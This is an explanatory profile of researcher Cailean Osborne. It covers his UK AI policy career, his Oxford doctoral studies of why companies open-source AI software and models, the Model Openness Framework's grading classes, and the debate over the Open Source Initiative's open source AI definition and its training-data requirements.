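# Cailean Osborne: from UK AI policy to research on open source AI

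## Who is Cailean Osborne, and how did a government policy adviser come to study open source AI?

Cailean Osborne is a social data scientist who studies open source AI, meaning the software, models and datasets that developers publish for anyone to use, study, change and pass on. He worked on AI policy for the UK government, then did a doctorate at Oxford on why companies give AI technology away. While still a student, he joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects. His work is relevant to regulators because the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for "open source" AI, and they need to know what the phrase covers. Osborne co-wrote the Model Openness Framework, a scheme for grading how much of a model its developers have released. He said in the Open Source Initiative's interview *Cailean Osborne* that the Initiative, which maintains the standard definition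 of open source, had used the framework's 16 components to review models.

Most of the public record of Osborne's career comes from his own speaker notes, university profiles and thesis preface. Government documents confirm much of the context but rarely name individual officials.

### From history to AI policy

Osborne first studied history. Grand Union DTP's *Cailean Osborne*, a profile on the site of the training partnership that funded his doctorate, lists a first-class MA in history from the University of Edinburgh (an undergraduate degree in Scotland) and an MSc with distinction in Social Science of the Internet from Oxford. OpenForum Europe's *Cailean Osborne*, a 2023 speaker note, also mentions study at UC Santa Barbara, without dates or a degree. He did the MSc at the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies the internet's place in society. The institute's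 profile page, *Cailean Osborne*, lists him as an MSc student from October 2017 to September 2019.

He then became International Policy Lead at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an expert body that advised the UK government on the trustworthy use of data and AI. His profiles do not give the months, but he recalls working in government around 2020 and still working there in the summer of 2021.

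The government had announced the Centre in its 2017 Autumn Budget. In a review of its first two years, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) reported that it had grown from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021, and that its annual budget had risen from £2.5 million to £4.5 million. Its two largest pieces of work were policy reviews. The first, from February 2020, examined online targeting, the use of personal data to choose which advertisements and posts people see. It recommended that a regulator oversee social media platforms' targeting systems, with the power to audit their algorithms. The second, from November 2020, examined bias in algorithmic decisions in policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. Its central point was that an organisation stays accountable for its decisions whether a person or an algorithm makes them. The Centre's hands-on work included advising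 on the rollout of the NHS contact tracing app and helping the Ministry of Defence write ethical principles for AI. The Centre favoured helping existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors over creating a single new AI regulator. It closed its advisory board in September 2023, two years after Osborne left for Oxford.

In the same 2021 review, the outgoing chair, Roger Taylor, described the team as "plugged into global policy conversations" and gave the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI as examples. Osborne reports having served as a UK delegate at both.

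The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, then had 47 member states. Its Ad Hoc Committee on AI (CAHAI) examined whether those states should agree a legal framework for AI. Governments sent national representatives, who were meant to have recognised expertise in digital governance or the legal implications of AI. The Council's factsheet *CAHAI Composition* (2022) also lists six observer states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, along with 26 internet companies and 17 organisations from human rights, civil society and academia. Some later speaker notes, including FOSS Backstage's *Cailean Osborne* (2025), refer to the "Committee on AI" instead. That successor body began work in 2022, after Osborne had started his doctorate, so the older name in the Grand Union profile fits the dates better.

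The Global Partnership on AI is a forum, with a secretariat at the OECD, where governments and outside experts work on applied questions of AI policy. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) records that the UK helped found it and had recently announced £1 million for its research on data trusts, a form of stewardship for shared data. Osborne's profiles don't date either delegation or describe the positions he took there. They show that he had first-hand experience of international AI policy, but not that he shaped it.

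The National AI Strategy is the most ambitious item on Osborne's CV. According to the speaker note *Cailean Osborne* (2025), from the OFA Symposium held in November 2025, he co-authored it while at the Centre. The strategy was a ten-year plan for investment in AI, its adoption across the economy and its regulation. The government presented it to Parliament in September 2021 in the name of the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A library catalogue entry lists only two departments and the Office for AI, the unit then responsible for AI policy, as its creators. British policy papers usually credit institutions, so the absence of Osborne's name is weak evidence either way. In the Centre's own review, Taylor wrote in July 2021 that the team was working closely with the Office for AI to support the strategy's development. This makes it quite plausible that Osborne contributed,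 but it doesn't show how much, and the claim that he co-authored the strategy still rests on his speaker note.

### The missing subject

Osborne dates his interest in open source AI to around 2020. He told the Open Source Initiative that the subject "never came up in policy discussions" while he worked in government, which surprised him because AI research relied on it so heavily. In his earlier studies he had regularly used open source tools such as scikit-learn, a free library of standard machine learning methods, and PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. He followed the subject in his own time and eventually decided to do a doctorate on it.

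Osborne (2025) repeats the point in the preface to his thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, recalling that in the summer of 2021 open source "did not even make it into" the national strategy. This is slightly too strong, because the strategy includes a box celebrating the London company DeepMind for open-sourcing the code of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of British research success. The documents of the time otherwise support his memory. The strategy's summary of key actions includes plans to consider publishing more government datasets and to build an open repository of AI challenges, but nothing on open source software. The strategy attributes progress in AI to access to people, data, computing power and finance, and does not list shared software. The Centre's two-year review does not discuss open source software either.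 If Osborne did help draft the strategy, he saw the omission first-hand, but neither the interview nor the preface explains why the subject was left out.

Osborne begins the thesis by comparing machine learning in 2007 with AI development in 2024. In 2007, sixteen researchers published a call for open source software in machine learning. Few of their colleagues released code with their papers, so others spent months rebuilding published algorithms before they could improve on them. By 2024, Osborne reports, AI developers could use more than a million open source software repositories on GitHub, the most popular site for sharing code. Much of the field had come to depend on common tools, and some of the most important came from very large companies, including PyTorch from Meta and its rival TensorFlow from Google. Anyone trying to govern AI therefore had reason to ask what those companies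 wanted in return, and Osborne made this the question of the doctorate.

### What developers share, and where

Software is open source if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Code that a company puts on a public website is not open source if the company forbids others to build a product with it.

AI models complicate this, because the code is only part of what makes a model work. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Without the weights, someone who has the code must pay to train the model again. The weights let people run and adapt the model, but they may have no way to find out which data it was trained on. Osborne calls a model "open" when its developers publish both its weights and its architecture (the design of the network) under an open licence.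 He uses "open source AI" as an umbrella term for the communities and resources that produce such models, including software and datasets. Others use the same phrase for a single system that passes a formal test, and much of the argument over openness starts from that difference.

Developers share most of these models on the Hugging Face Hub, a website run by the start-up Hugging Face. It hosts models and datasets roughly as GitHub hosts code, and it grew very fast during Osborne's research. The Hub had over a million model repositories according to his thesis, and almost two million by July 2025 according to *Charting a path forward for global collaboration in open source AI* (Osborne, 2025). Osborne remembers open source AI as a niche subject when he applied to Oxford in November 2020, but by the time he finished, AI researchers and developers discussed it constantly.

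### Oxford, Beijing and the Linux Foundation

The Oxford Internet Institute lists Osborne as a DPhil (PhD) student from September 2021. Mark Graham of the Institute and Xiaowen Dong of Oxford's engineering department supervised the work, a pairing that suited a project combining interviews with analysis of large amounts of data from code-sharing sites. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council funded the research.

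Osborne's government experience helped his research. He wanted to interview the coordinator and deputy coordinator of France's AI strategy for a study of scikit-learn, a project with deep French roots, and he reports that a relationship from his time in government made this relatively easy. He also acknowledges that people who took him for a policy insider may have answered his questions differently.

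During the 2023–24 academic year, he spent six months as a visiting researcher in Professor Minghui Zhou's Open Source Software Data Analytics Lab at Peking University. His scholarship had also paid for a two-month Mandarin summer school in Taipei.

The end of the doctorate is harder to date than the beginning. Osborne signed the thesis acknowledgements on 30 December 2024, and the title page is dated 31 March 2025. But the programme for FOSS Backstage, a conference where he spoke on 10 March, already lists him as "Dr". He probably passed his examination early in 2025 and put the later date on the final copy he deposited with the university.

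By then he had worked at the Linux Foundation for more than two years. The Foundation is named after the Linux operating system, but it now hosts many kinds of open source projects, and member companies provide much of its funding. A company that wants rivals to help develop its software can hand the project to the Foundation so that no single firm controls it. LF AI & Data, part of the Foundation, presents itself as a "neutral host" for AI and data projects. A separate division, Linux Foundation Research, runs surveys and interviews and publishes reports on open source.

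Osborne arrived for a summer internship, which became a part-time job, and he dates his work there from June 2022. His projects were mainly about how governments use and fund open source software. In 2023 his title was Researcher, and a speaker note for that year's COSCUP conference, *Cailean Osborne*, describes him as supporting the Foundation's research arm.

Osborne's job at the Linux Foundation overlapped awkwardly with his thesis, because one of its four studies examines AI software that companies had donated to the Foundation. He writes that he often heard critics, especially Europeans, complain that the Foundation mainly serves its corporate members on a "pay to play" basis, and he acknowledges that working there may have softened his own criticism of companies without his noticing. He also thinks the affiliation made people more willing to give him interviews and may have influenced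 what they told him. To limit these effects, he relied on his doctoral funding and kept written notes on how his own position might affect the research. Those steps are reasonable but depend on his own judgement, so the connection is still relevant when reading the donations study.

By March 2025 Osborne had become a Senior Researcher at the Linux Foundation. The FOSS Backstage programme gives him that title, as does *Cailean Osborne*, his guest page for the 20 March episode of CHAOSScast, a podcast about measuring the health of open source projects. The best evidence is an article by Osborne that the Foundation published on its website in July 2025. The Foundation used the same title in the author's note and described his work as research and advocacy for openness in AI. The OFA Symposium still listed him as a Senior Researcher at the Foundation on 18 November 2025.

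That statement, from November 2025, is the most recent dated public evidence of his senior post, though he may well still hold it. His Oxford Internet Institute profile was out of date in June 2026. It still listed him as a DPhil student and a Researcher at the Foundation, both of which had stopped being true by the spring of 2025.

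## What did the Oxford doctorate find about why companies open-source AI?

Osborne's thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, found that companies open-source AI mainly because they expect to gain outside help with development, wider use of their technology, and influence over which tools become standard. He asked why and how companies take part in open source AI, and how their involvement affects the way developers build and govern it. The thesis consists of four separate papers, and most of its figures describe the field in 2022 and 2023.

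Companies often describe their releases as "democratising" AI. Osborne cites Seger and colleagues, who list four things the phrase can mean: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing the decisions. Most people who use the phrase mean one of the first two. Some executives are frank about their companies' self-interest. When Meta released its Llama 2 model in 2023, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that "Openness isn't altruism". Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that PyTorch's popularity was valuable because Meta could easily build other people's PyTorch research into its own systems. Osborne wanted to know whether companies other than the largest ones had similar reasons, and what happened inside the projects after outsiders joined.

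### Rivals working on one company's software

Market rivals often write open source software together, mixing co-operation and competition in what researchers call open source co-opetition. Most earlier studies of it looked at projects run by neutral foundations. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024), which Osborne wrote with five co-authors from the Peking University lab, examines projects that a single company starts, hosts and governs. The team found only two earlier case studies of co-opetition in such projects, on Google's Android and Apple's WebKit.

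They chose the three company-run projects with the most contributors from a list of 184 open source AI projects: Meta's PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and adapting models. Their data stop on 12 September 2022 because Meta gave PyTorch to the Linux Foundation that month.

The basic unit of the study was the commit, a saved change to the code. The team had to work out who employed each developer at the time of each commit. Email addresses showed the employer of 49% of TensorFlow's contributors, 37% of PyTorch's and only 9% of Transformers'. For the others, the team used GitHub profiles and web searches, which took three people a week, and they dropped anyone with fewer than five commits. They counted two companies as collaborating if their developers changed the same file during the same release cycle.

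| Project | Host company | Host's share of commits | Host's share of lines of code | People who made half the commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta | 84% | 84% | 43 |
| TensorFlow | Google | 85% | 34% | 78 |
| Transformers | Hugging Face | 91% | 94% | 5 |

The host's shares leave out volunteers and developers whose employer the team could not identify. The host dominates all three projects by commits, but Google's staff account for only about a third of TensorFlow's lines of code, slightly less than Nvidia, Intel and IBM combined.

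The projects also differed in who worked with whom. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, outside companies often worked on the same files as each other. In Transformers, most connections involved Hugging Face, even though the company calls itself "the AI community building the future". The team could not say whether this was due to Hugging Face's policies or to how the software is structured.

Osborne emailed 350 developers at outside companies to learn why the companies took part, and interviewed the ten who agreed. Chip makers had the clearest business reasons. If PyTorch ran badly on a firm's chips, customers would buy a competitor's. One developer described regular closed-door meetings with Meta about unreleased hardware and software, and recalled urging Meta not to let AMD's work slow down their own team. Everyone could see the finished code, but there were "things that you will just not know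 as an outsider".

Other companies worked under contract. Meta hired the consultancy Quansight to help build PyTorch, and Quansight became the project's second-largest corporate contributor. Many developers were not carrying out a company strategy. They fixed a bug they had run into at work, or contributed as a hobby from an account under their employer's name. So some of the work the team credited to outside companies was closer to volunteering.

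The interviewees' main worry was that a host can change a project's rules on its own. One worked for a start-up that used text-generation-inference, a Hugging Face tool for running language models. Hugging Face replaced the tool's permissive licence with a restrictive one without consulting the community. The start-up and several other companies made their own copy of the software and continued developing it, and the start-up stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects altogether. TensorFlow contributors complained that Google made its plans internally and that outsiders could not see where the project was going.

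Ten interviews are weak evidence for general claims. Only two of the interviewees had worked on Transformers, and Quansight was the only contractor in the sample. The commit data are stronger evidence, but they end before the release of ChatGPT, and the mix of companies in these projects has probably changed since then.

### Why give a project away?

Control is useful to the company that hosts a project, so it's puzzling that companies sometimes give it up. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is Osborne's study of 43 AI software projects that their owners donated to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. The donors ranged from start-ups to IBM, Samsung and Tencent. Forty-two projects went to LF AI & Data, the Foundation's AI division, and PyTorch went to a new PyTorch Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation.

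Osborne collected the presentations in which donors asked the Foundation to take their projects, and the blog posts in which they later announced the donations. He also surveyed the projects' maintainers (the developers who run them), received answers about 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two Foundation staff members. He sorted the reasons he found into a grid, shown here in shortened form.

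| | Individual developers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Giving back to open source; personal reputation | Neutral governance; corporate reputation |
| Economic | Career prospects; the Foundation's help with marketing and outreach | Outside contributors; lower development costs; recruitment |
| Technological | Keeping the project alive; better collaboration tools | Wider adoption; faster development; influence over standards |

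The grid's column for individuals is less expected than the rest. Developers began 38% of the donations in the questionnaire, compared with 44% for managers, and people in both roles began most of the others. The creator of Ludwig, a machine learning tool from Uber, called the project his "baby" and donated it so it would survive his departure. The team behind Kedro, a tool from a management consultancy, wanted to use Slack and Discord, which their employer made difficult.

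Companies' most widely shared reason for open-sourcing AI was to attract new contributors, which all 16 respondents said was important. Wider adoption was important to 88%, and shaping industry standards to 63%. Each respondent accounts for about six percentage points, so this ranking is only a rough guide.

Osborne argues that the other gains depend on giving up sole control. The donation changed who made decisions about the software, but not who was allowed to use it, because it was already open source. A company that adapts its products to a rival's software risks the rival later changing the licence or steering the project elsewhere, which economists call a hold-up problem. A neutral foundation reduces this risk and gives other companies a reason to invest. Ludwig's creator said that companies avoid contributing to a potential competitor's project because they don't trust it to be fully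 open. Customers can have a similar worry. Kedro's clients asked what would happen to the software if its team disappeared.

In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne calls companies' donations a strategic calculation and writes that "there is no such thing as a free lunch". In the thesis, he thanks his supervisor, Graham, for reminding him of this.

The grid records what donors hoped for, which may differ from what they got. Yue and Nagle (2024) studied PyTorch after Meta donated it. Osborne reports that they found no rise in overall activity. Meta contributed significantly less, while chip makers and other producers of complementary products contributed more. Companies that mainly use PyTorch, such as app developers and cloud providers, contributed about as much as before.

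This fits the hold-up argument fairly well, because chip makers depend heavily on PyTorch working with their products and so had the most to fear from a single owner. It fits less well with the hope of a larger workforce, the one reason every respondent had called important. A Kedro maintainer had already rejected outside contributions that were "not up to scratch", and Ludwig's creator said newcomers needed mentoring, which took time and money.

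PyTorch already had a large community when Meta donated it, so Meta may have wanted something other than to build one. Several interviewees thought it was trying to make PyTorch the industry standard, and one called the donation "a death knell to TensorFlow". These interviewees worked on other projects and were guessing. None of PyTorch's maintainers answered the questionnaire or agreed to an interview, even after the Foundation's executive director approached them on Osborne's behalf.

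Osborne names his job at the Linux Foundation as the main threat to the study's credibility. The job also gave him the idea for the study. He learned before the public did that Meta planned to donate PyTorch, and he became familiar with reasons that Meta left out of its announcements. He tried to keep the study independent by recruiting donors through public mailing lists and contact details, and by telling interviewees that he would not share their data with the Foundation. He also describes a bias against companies, because he is naturally inclined to be critical of their interests in open source.

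The choice of cases limits the study at least as seriously. It covers only projects that companies donated to the Linux Foundation, so it can show what donors say they want, but not how they differ from companies that considered donating and decided to keep control.

### Who uses and builds open models

For *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), Osborne worked with Jennifer Ding and Hannah Kirk to measure activity on the Hugging Face Hub. In October 2023 they collected records of 348,181 models, 65,761 datasets and 156,642 "spaces", small web applications for trying out models. By July 2025 the Hub held more than five times as many models.

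About 1% of models on the Hub accounted for 99% of downloads, while 71% had none. Osborne and his co-authors write that most models "have not been downloaded once", but this goes too far. The Hub's counter covered only the previous 30 days, so a model with a count of zero might have been popular the year before. Even so, only 86 models passed a million downloads in that month, and the authors suggest that policymakers could realistically oversee a group that small.

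Most developers also appeared to work alone. The authors counted two people as collaborators if both had committed changes to the same model's repository, the folder that holds its files and their history. By that measure, 89% of about 100,000 developers had no collaborators. The other 10,524 formed loose groups around a small, closely connected core.

Lone work is also common in ordinary open source software, and the measure misses a great deal. A company may train a model privately with a large team and upload it from one account. Two people may also commit to the same repository without working together. The 89% figure describes activity on the Hub after a model is uploaded, and is a poor guide to how many people made the model.

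The authors used the spaces to find out which models people built applications with. Only three models appeared in 1,000 or more spaces. Of the 100 most used models, Meta made eight, Google seven, Stability AI five, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Fudan University four each. The authors conclude that a few organisations hold most of the influence in open source AI. Their numbers support a weaker claim, since those six organisations made only about a third of the top 100, and one individual user made five.

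They also looked at which models people combined with others in the same application. EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, came first with 15 of the top 100, ahead of Meta with 12. BigScience, a volunteer collaboration that Hugging Face helped organise, had nine. Attention on the Hub was very concentrated in 2023, but it did not all go to big technology companies.

About 65% of models and 72% of datasets had no licence, which leaves users unsure what they may legally do with them. Models with permissive licences attracted the most activity, followed by those with restrictive licences and then those with none. This doesn't prove that licences cause activity, because developers who expect others to use their work are probably more likely to choose one. The authors suggested that Hugging Face add a simple menu of licences and explain the advantages and drawbacks of each.

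### Paying for a project that no company owns

The last paper is about an alternative to company control. Scikit-learn, the free machine learning library, began in 2007 as a Google Summer of Code project. Researchers relaunched it with backing from Inria, France's national computer science institute, and published the first version in 2010. It had 2,752 contributors by November 2023.

*Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024) is a case study of how scikit-learn is funded. Inria has supported the project since 2010 with salaries, research grants and office space. Since 2018, companies have been able to join a consortium for €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year, and the fee determines their level of participation in its technical and advisory committees. In November 2021, as part of its AI strategy, the French government announced a €32 million grant for scikit-learn,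 equal to 320 of the most expensive annual memberships.

Osborne interviewed 25 of scikit-learn's maintainers and funders. He asked where the two groups' interests matched or clashed, and what the maintainers saw as the benefits and drawbacks of public and private money. Public and private money come with different conditions. Private sponsors get more involvement in the committees if they pay more, and they can stop paying. Public money on this scale needs someone in government to push for it. Renaud Vedel, who coordinated the French AI strategy, told Osborne that he had just won internal support for funding scikit-learn. Osborne recommends ways for governments and companies to fund such projects together.

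The interviews probably give a better picture of the maintainers and the French state than of the companies. Osborne already knew Vedel, and he got to know the team over more than a year, visiting them near Paris and joining them for lunch. Gaël Varoquaux, one of scikit-learn's founders, told him he saw it as a "political project" against the dominance of big technology firms. The corporate sponsors were much harder to reach. The team's community manager emailed the consortium twice on Osborne's behalf, the second time offering three €50 shopping vouchers, and got one reply. Osborne found another sponsor at a hackathon. Two company representatives stressed their social responsibility to support open source, which Osborne took to be more a public relations message than a personal view.

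### How far this democratises AI

The word "democratise" best fits the use of open source AI. Anyone can download PyTorch, scikit-learn or hundreds of thousands of models for free, and a small company or university can build on them. Development has spread much less than use. Outsiders can propose changes to a company's project, but the company's employees make most of the changes, and firms with business ties to the company learn its plans first.

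Donating software to a foundation spreads decision-making, mostly among large companies. The PyTorch Foundation's first governing board had nine members: AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Hugging Face, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. This limits Meta's control, but the public has no seat. The board handles strategy and money, while PyTorch's technical leadership stayed the same. When Osborne finished the thesis, he knew of no company that had handed an AI model to a neutral foundation in the same way.

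None of the four papers measures who earns money from open source AI. Osborne's review of other research suggests that free software does little to change who earns money from AI, because developers still need chips and data centres to train and run large models. He says Nvidia has a near-monopoly in AI chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. All four sit on PyTorch's board and gain when more people use it.

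## What does Osborne think "open" should mean in AI?

Osborne thinks "open" should tell people which parts of a model they can have and what they may do with them. He prefers to call a single model an "open model" or "open-weight model", and he objects when developers market one as "open source" without meeting the standard for open source software. He put these views into the Model Openness Framework and volunteered on the Open Source Initiative's project to define open source AI. He is stricter about licences than about training data, which people argue about most.

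### One label for many parts

Along with a language model's weights and architecture, its developers produce a cleaned training dataset, code that trains and tests the model, and documents that describe the results. They can publish any of these and keep the rest private. Osborne reviewed supposedly open source models for the Open Source Initiative in 2024 and said he found little beyond the weights, a model card (a short document about a model's uses and performance) and sometimes a technical report.

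Companies often market such models as "open source" even though their licences or missing parts do not meet the standard, a practice critics call open-washing. Meta's Llama 2 is a well-known case. Anyone who accepted the terms could download the weights, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence. The terms also barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models. An open source licence has to allow use for any purpose, so White, Haddad, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, do not count Llama 2's licence as one.

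They attribute some of the mislabelling to confusion. Many developers use familiar software licences, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, without realising that these suit code better than models. Others adapt a model that has a restrictive licence and release the result under Apache 2.0, which they have no legal right to do. People who build on that version may unknowingly break the original licence.

### How the Model Openness Framework grades a model

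The framework came out of the Generative AI Commons, an open-membership group within LF AI & Data. The paper first appeared in March 2024. Matt White of the Linux Foundation is the lead author, and Osborne is one of six co-authors, who also include Ibrahim Haddad of the Foundation and Arnaud Le Hors of IBM. The paper gives Osborne's affiliation as Oxford, although he was also working part-time for the Foundation.

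The Model Openness Framework distinguishes completeness from openness. Completeness is how many of a model's parts the developers have released. A part is open if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. A part either has such a licence or it doesn't, so the framework grades only completeness.

The Model Openness Framework lists 17 parts of an AI model release. (Osborne mentioned 16 in the 2024 interview, and some passages of the paper still give that number.) It groups them into three classes, of which Class I is the highest. To qualify for a class, developers must release the parts it lists and those in any lower class.

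| Class | What developers must release | What other people can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use and adapt the model, and sell products built on it |
| II: Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, supporting software | See how training worked and check the developers' test results |
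| I: Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it, and weights saved during training | Audit the whole process and build a similar model |

The other two parts, sample outputs and metadata, are optional.

In *The Model Openness Framework*, the right licence depends on the kind of component. Code needs a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, while documents should ideally have a Creative Commons one. The authors treat weights as data and recommend an open data licence for them, though they also accept software licences. They warn that most software licences don't mention data, so a developer might later try to charge royalties on weights released under one. No one has tested this in law. The authors have since launched Open MDW, a licence written for AI models, according to a later version of the paper's abstract.

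Training data is an exception. Developers must provide it to reach Class I, but they can do so under any licence or none, so other people may be able to inspect data that they have no right to reuse.

Developers assess their own models. They list everything they made while building the model, match each item to one of the framework's parts, check the licences, and claim the highest class for which they have every required part. A free website, the Model Openness Tool, works out the class from the licences they enter and gives them a badge to display. No central authority checks the result, and the authors rely on other people to dispute false claims. This is a weak defence against open-washing, because a company that exaggerates in its marketing can also exaggerate in its self-assessment. But the self-assessment makes the claim specific, and anyone can check whether a file exists and what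 its licence says.

If a company releases a model's weights, model card and technical report under open licences, but no code or training data, the model doesn't qualify even for Class III under LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). The company must also publish the architecture as open source code, not just describe it in the report. It must provide evaluation results and a data card too, but it may already have done so, because it can include the results in the report and describe the training data in the model card. If there is an optimiser state (the information a training program saves so that it can resume later), the company must release that as well.

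With those additions, the model would be a Class III "Open Model", even though its training data was still secret. To reach Class II, the company would have to publish the code it used to train, run and evaluate the model, the evaluation data, and any supporting software it had written. If it had released the weights under terms like Llama 2's, the model would not qualify for any class, whatever else the company published.

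Other schemes define openness differently, and Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) compare several of them in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. Irene Solaiman places releases on a six-step scale from fully open to fully closed. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for development, adds conditions about ethical use. Garcia and colleagues offer ten simple rules for sharing models, which, like the framework, draw on the principles of open science.

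Osborne sometimes uses "open" more loosely than the framework does. Linåker and colleagues illustrate the spread of open models with the total number of models on the Hugging Face Hub. Many of those probably don't qualify as open under the framework, since most models in Osborne's earlier study of the Hub had no licence.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative wanted a test with a yes-or-no answer. According to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), more than 100 people from 27 countries helped write it. Osborne was one of the volunteers who used the framework's list of parts to review existing models, and he does not claim to have drafted the text. He said he joined to help establish an accurate definition and to learn from the other experts. He found the disagreements most interesting, especially over whether developers should release training data or only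 document it.

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its definition on 28 October 2024. To meet it, developers must release the weights and the complete code used to prepare the data and to train and run the model. They must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Models that passed the volunteers' reviews included Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the research institute AI2, and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that these results are not certifications.

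In a checklist based on the framework, the Open Source Initiative compares its definition to a bar across the framework's classes, but the requirements don't fully match. A Class II model fails the definition if its developers withhold the code used to prepare the training data, which the framework requires only for Class I. A model could also meet the definition without qualifying for Class III, because the checklist makes the model card and evaluation results optional.

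Osborne said in 2024 that people's language was improving, with fewer references to "open source models" and more to "open models". But Le Hors (2026), in the May presentation *MOT*, still lists "a lot of open-washing" and the lack of a consistent definition of "open" among the field's difficulties.

Osborne's main practical reason for wanting a clear definition is the EU's AI Act. He argues that unless we know which models count as open source, nobody can tell whether the Act's exemptions for them will work. Jordan Maris, the Initiative's EU policy analyst, says lawmakers struggled to define open source AI while negotiating the Act.

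The Act as adopted in 2024 has its own test, however. Developers of general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties if they publish the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model, under a free and open source licence. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. This test is closer to Class III than to the Initiative's definition, because developers can keep the training code and the data itself private. The Initiative's definition may influence how regulators interpret "open source", but it doesn't determine who gets the exemption.

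### Should developers have to release training data?

Osborne says data is crucial for training, testing and auditing models, but he does not think developers should always have to release it for a model to be called open source. Companies withhold data to keep a competitive advantage, protect personal data and avoid copyright lawsuits. Non-profits face lawsuits too. He gives the example of EleutherAI, which had to remove Books3, a collection of books, from its dataset The Pile. He also mentions the Kōrero Kaitiakitanga licence, which protects the interests of indigenous communities in New Zealand.

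An early draft of the Open Source Initiative's definition, version 0.0.8, let developers who could not release their data provide detailed information about it instead. Osborne called this "a reasonable halfway house". The draft asked for enough information to recreate an equivalent system with "the same or similar data", and gave examples of the details developers could provide. The final text, version 1.0, is stricter because it makes those details compulsory. Developers must describe all the training data, including data they cannot share, and explain how they obtained, selected and filtered it. They must also list all the data that is publicly available or that others can buy, and say where to get it.

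Critics wanted the data itself. Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected that the public still could not reproduce the scientific process of building these systems. In *[bug] OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study*, a post on the Initiative's forum, a critic accepted for the sake of argument that people can modify a model without its training data. The critic then asked how the definition could promise the freedom to study a system while allowing data that outsiders cannot see.

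The Initiative replies that the law often allows developers to train on data but not to share it. EU copyright law treats training and redistribution differently, and patients may agree to the use of their records to train a medical model but not to their publication. Communities also protect much indigenous knowledge through rules that conflict with open licences. If the definition required open data, the Initiative argues, open source AI would become a tiny niche while companies with closed models continued to train on everything else. It suggests that a hospital could use a good description of another hospital's data to build a matching dataset from its own patients.

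This is a good argument against a rule that would exclude most of medicine, but it doesn't answer the forum objection. The Initiative accepts that training data is important for studying a model, and an outsider can't find a mislabelled record, or a test question that ended up in the training set, from a description of the data. Rebuilding the model from similar data is also a poor check on the original, because if the new model behaves differently, the cause could be the data or a mistake in the published method.

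The legal reply also leaves out competitive advantage, the first reason on Osborne's list. In its answers, the Initiative limits the exception to data that developers cannot share "for explainable reasons", such as personal information, but the definition itself contains no explanation of "unshareable".

In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, one forum contributor proposed a compromise that would require training data to be public, even if its licence is not open. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that Amazon hosts for free, would qualify. Some models would pass even a stricter rule that required open data. According to the Initiative's 2025 report, AI2 is training its OLMo models entirely on open datasets. Osborne also hopes for more open datasets, and praises Hugging Face's FineWeb for its detailed documentation.

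The dispute continued in late 2026. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, still opposed the definition after a year. Some opponents don't think the term "open source" can apply to AI at all. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) reported that the Initiative was preparing recommendations to its board for an updated version. On 21 October 2026 the Initiative hosted a small group of invited experts for the first of a series of "salons" about the definition's future. Its website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December.

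Some policy advisers want governments to act before there is an agreed definition. *Europe and Open Source AI*, an August 2026 report, calls the definition "unsettled" but recommends that the EU adopt the Initiative's version as the minimum for funding. The EU would then use the Model Openness Framework, among other standards, to reward projects that release more.

### Does openness make AI safer?

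Osborne said in the 2024 interview that open models urgently need to become easier to audit, and therefore safer. He cited Linus's Law, the open source maxim that any bug is easy to find if enough people look, but conceded that models are more complex than source code. He said that secrecy about parts such as training data was holding back adoption, because potential users could not check the models properly.

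The saying has some support in software. White and colleagues give the example of XZ, a compression tool in which an engineer discovered a hidden backdoor in 2024. But programmers cannot read a model's weights line by line as they can read code. The Initiative itself describes the behaviour of large language models as often unpredictable and inexplicable.

Published weights help outside researchers, who can run as many tests as they like without the developer's permission and examine the model's internal workings. But their attention is limited, and most of the models in Osborne's own study of the Hub had no recent downloads. His position on data also weakens his safety argument. If auditors need the training data to check a model properly, accepting a description of the data instead means accepting a less thorough audit. He hopes more developers will publish their data, but he doesn't say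 how auditors should manage without it.

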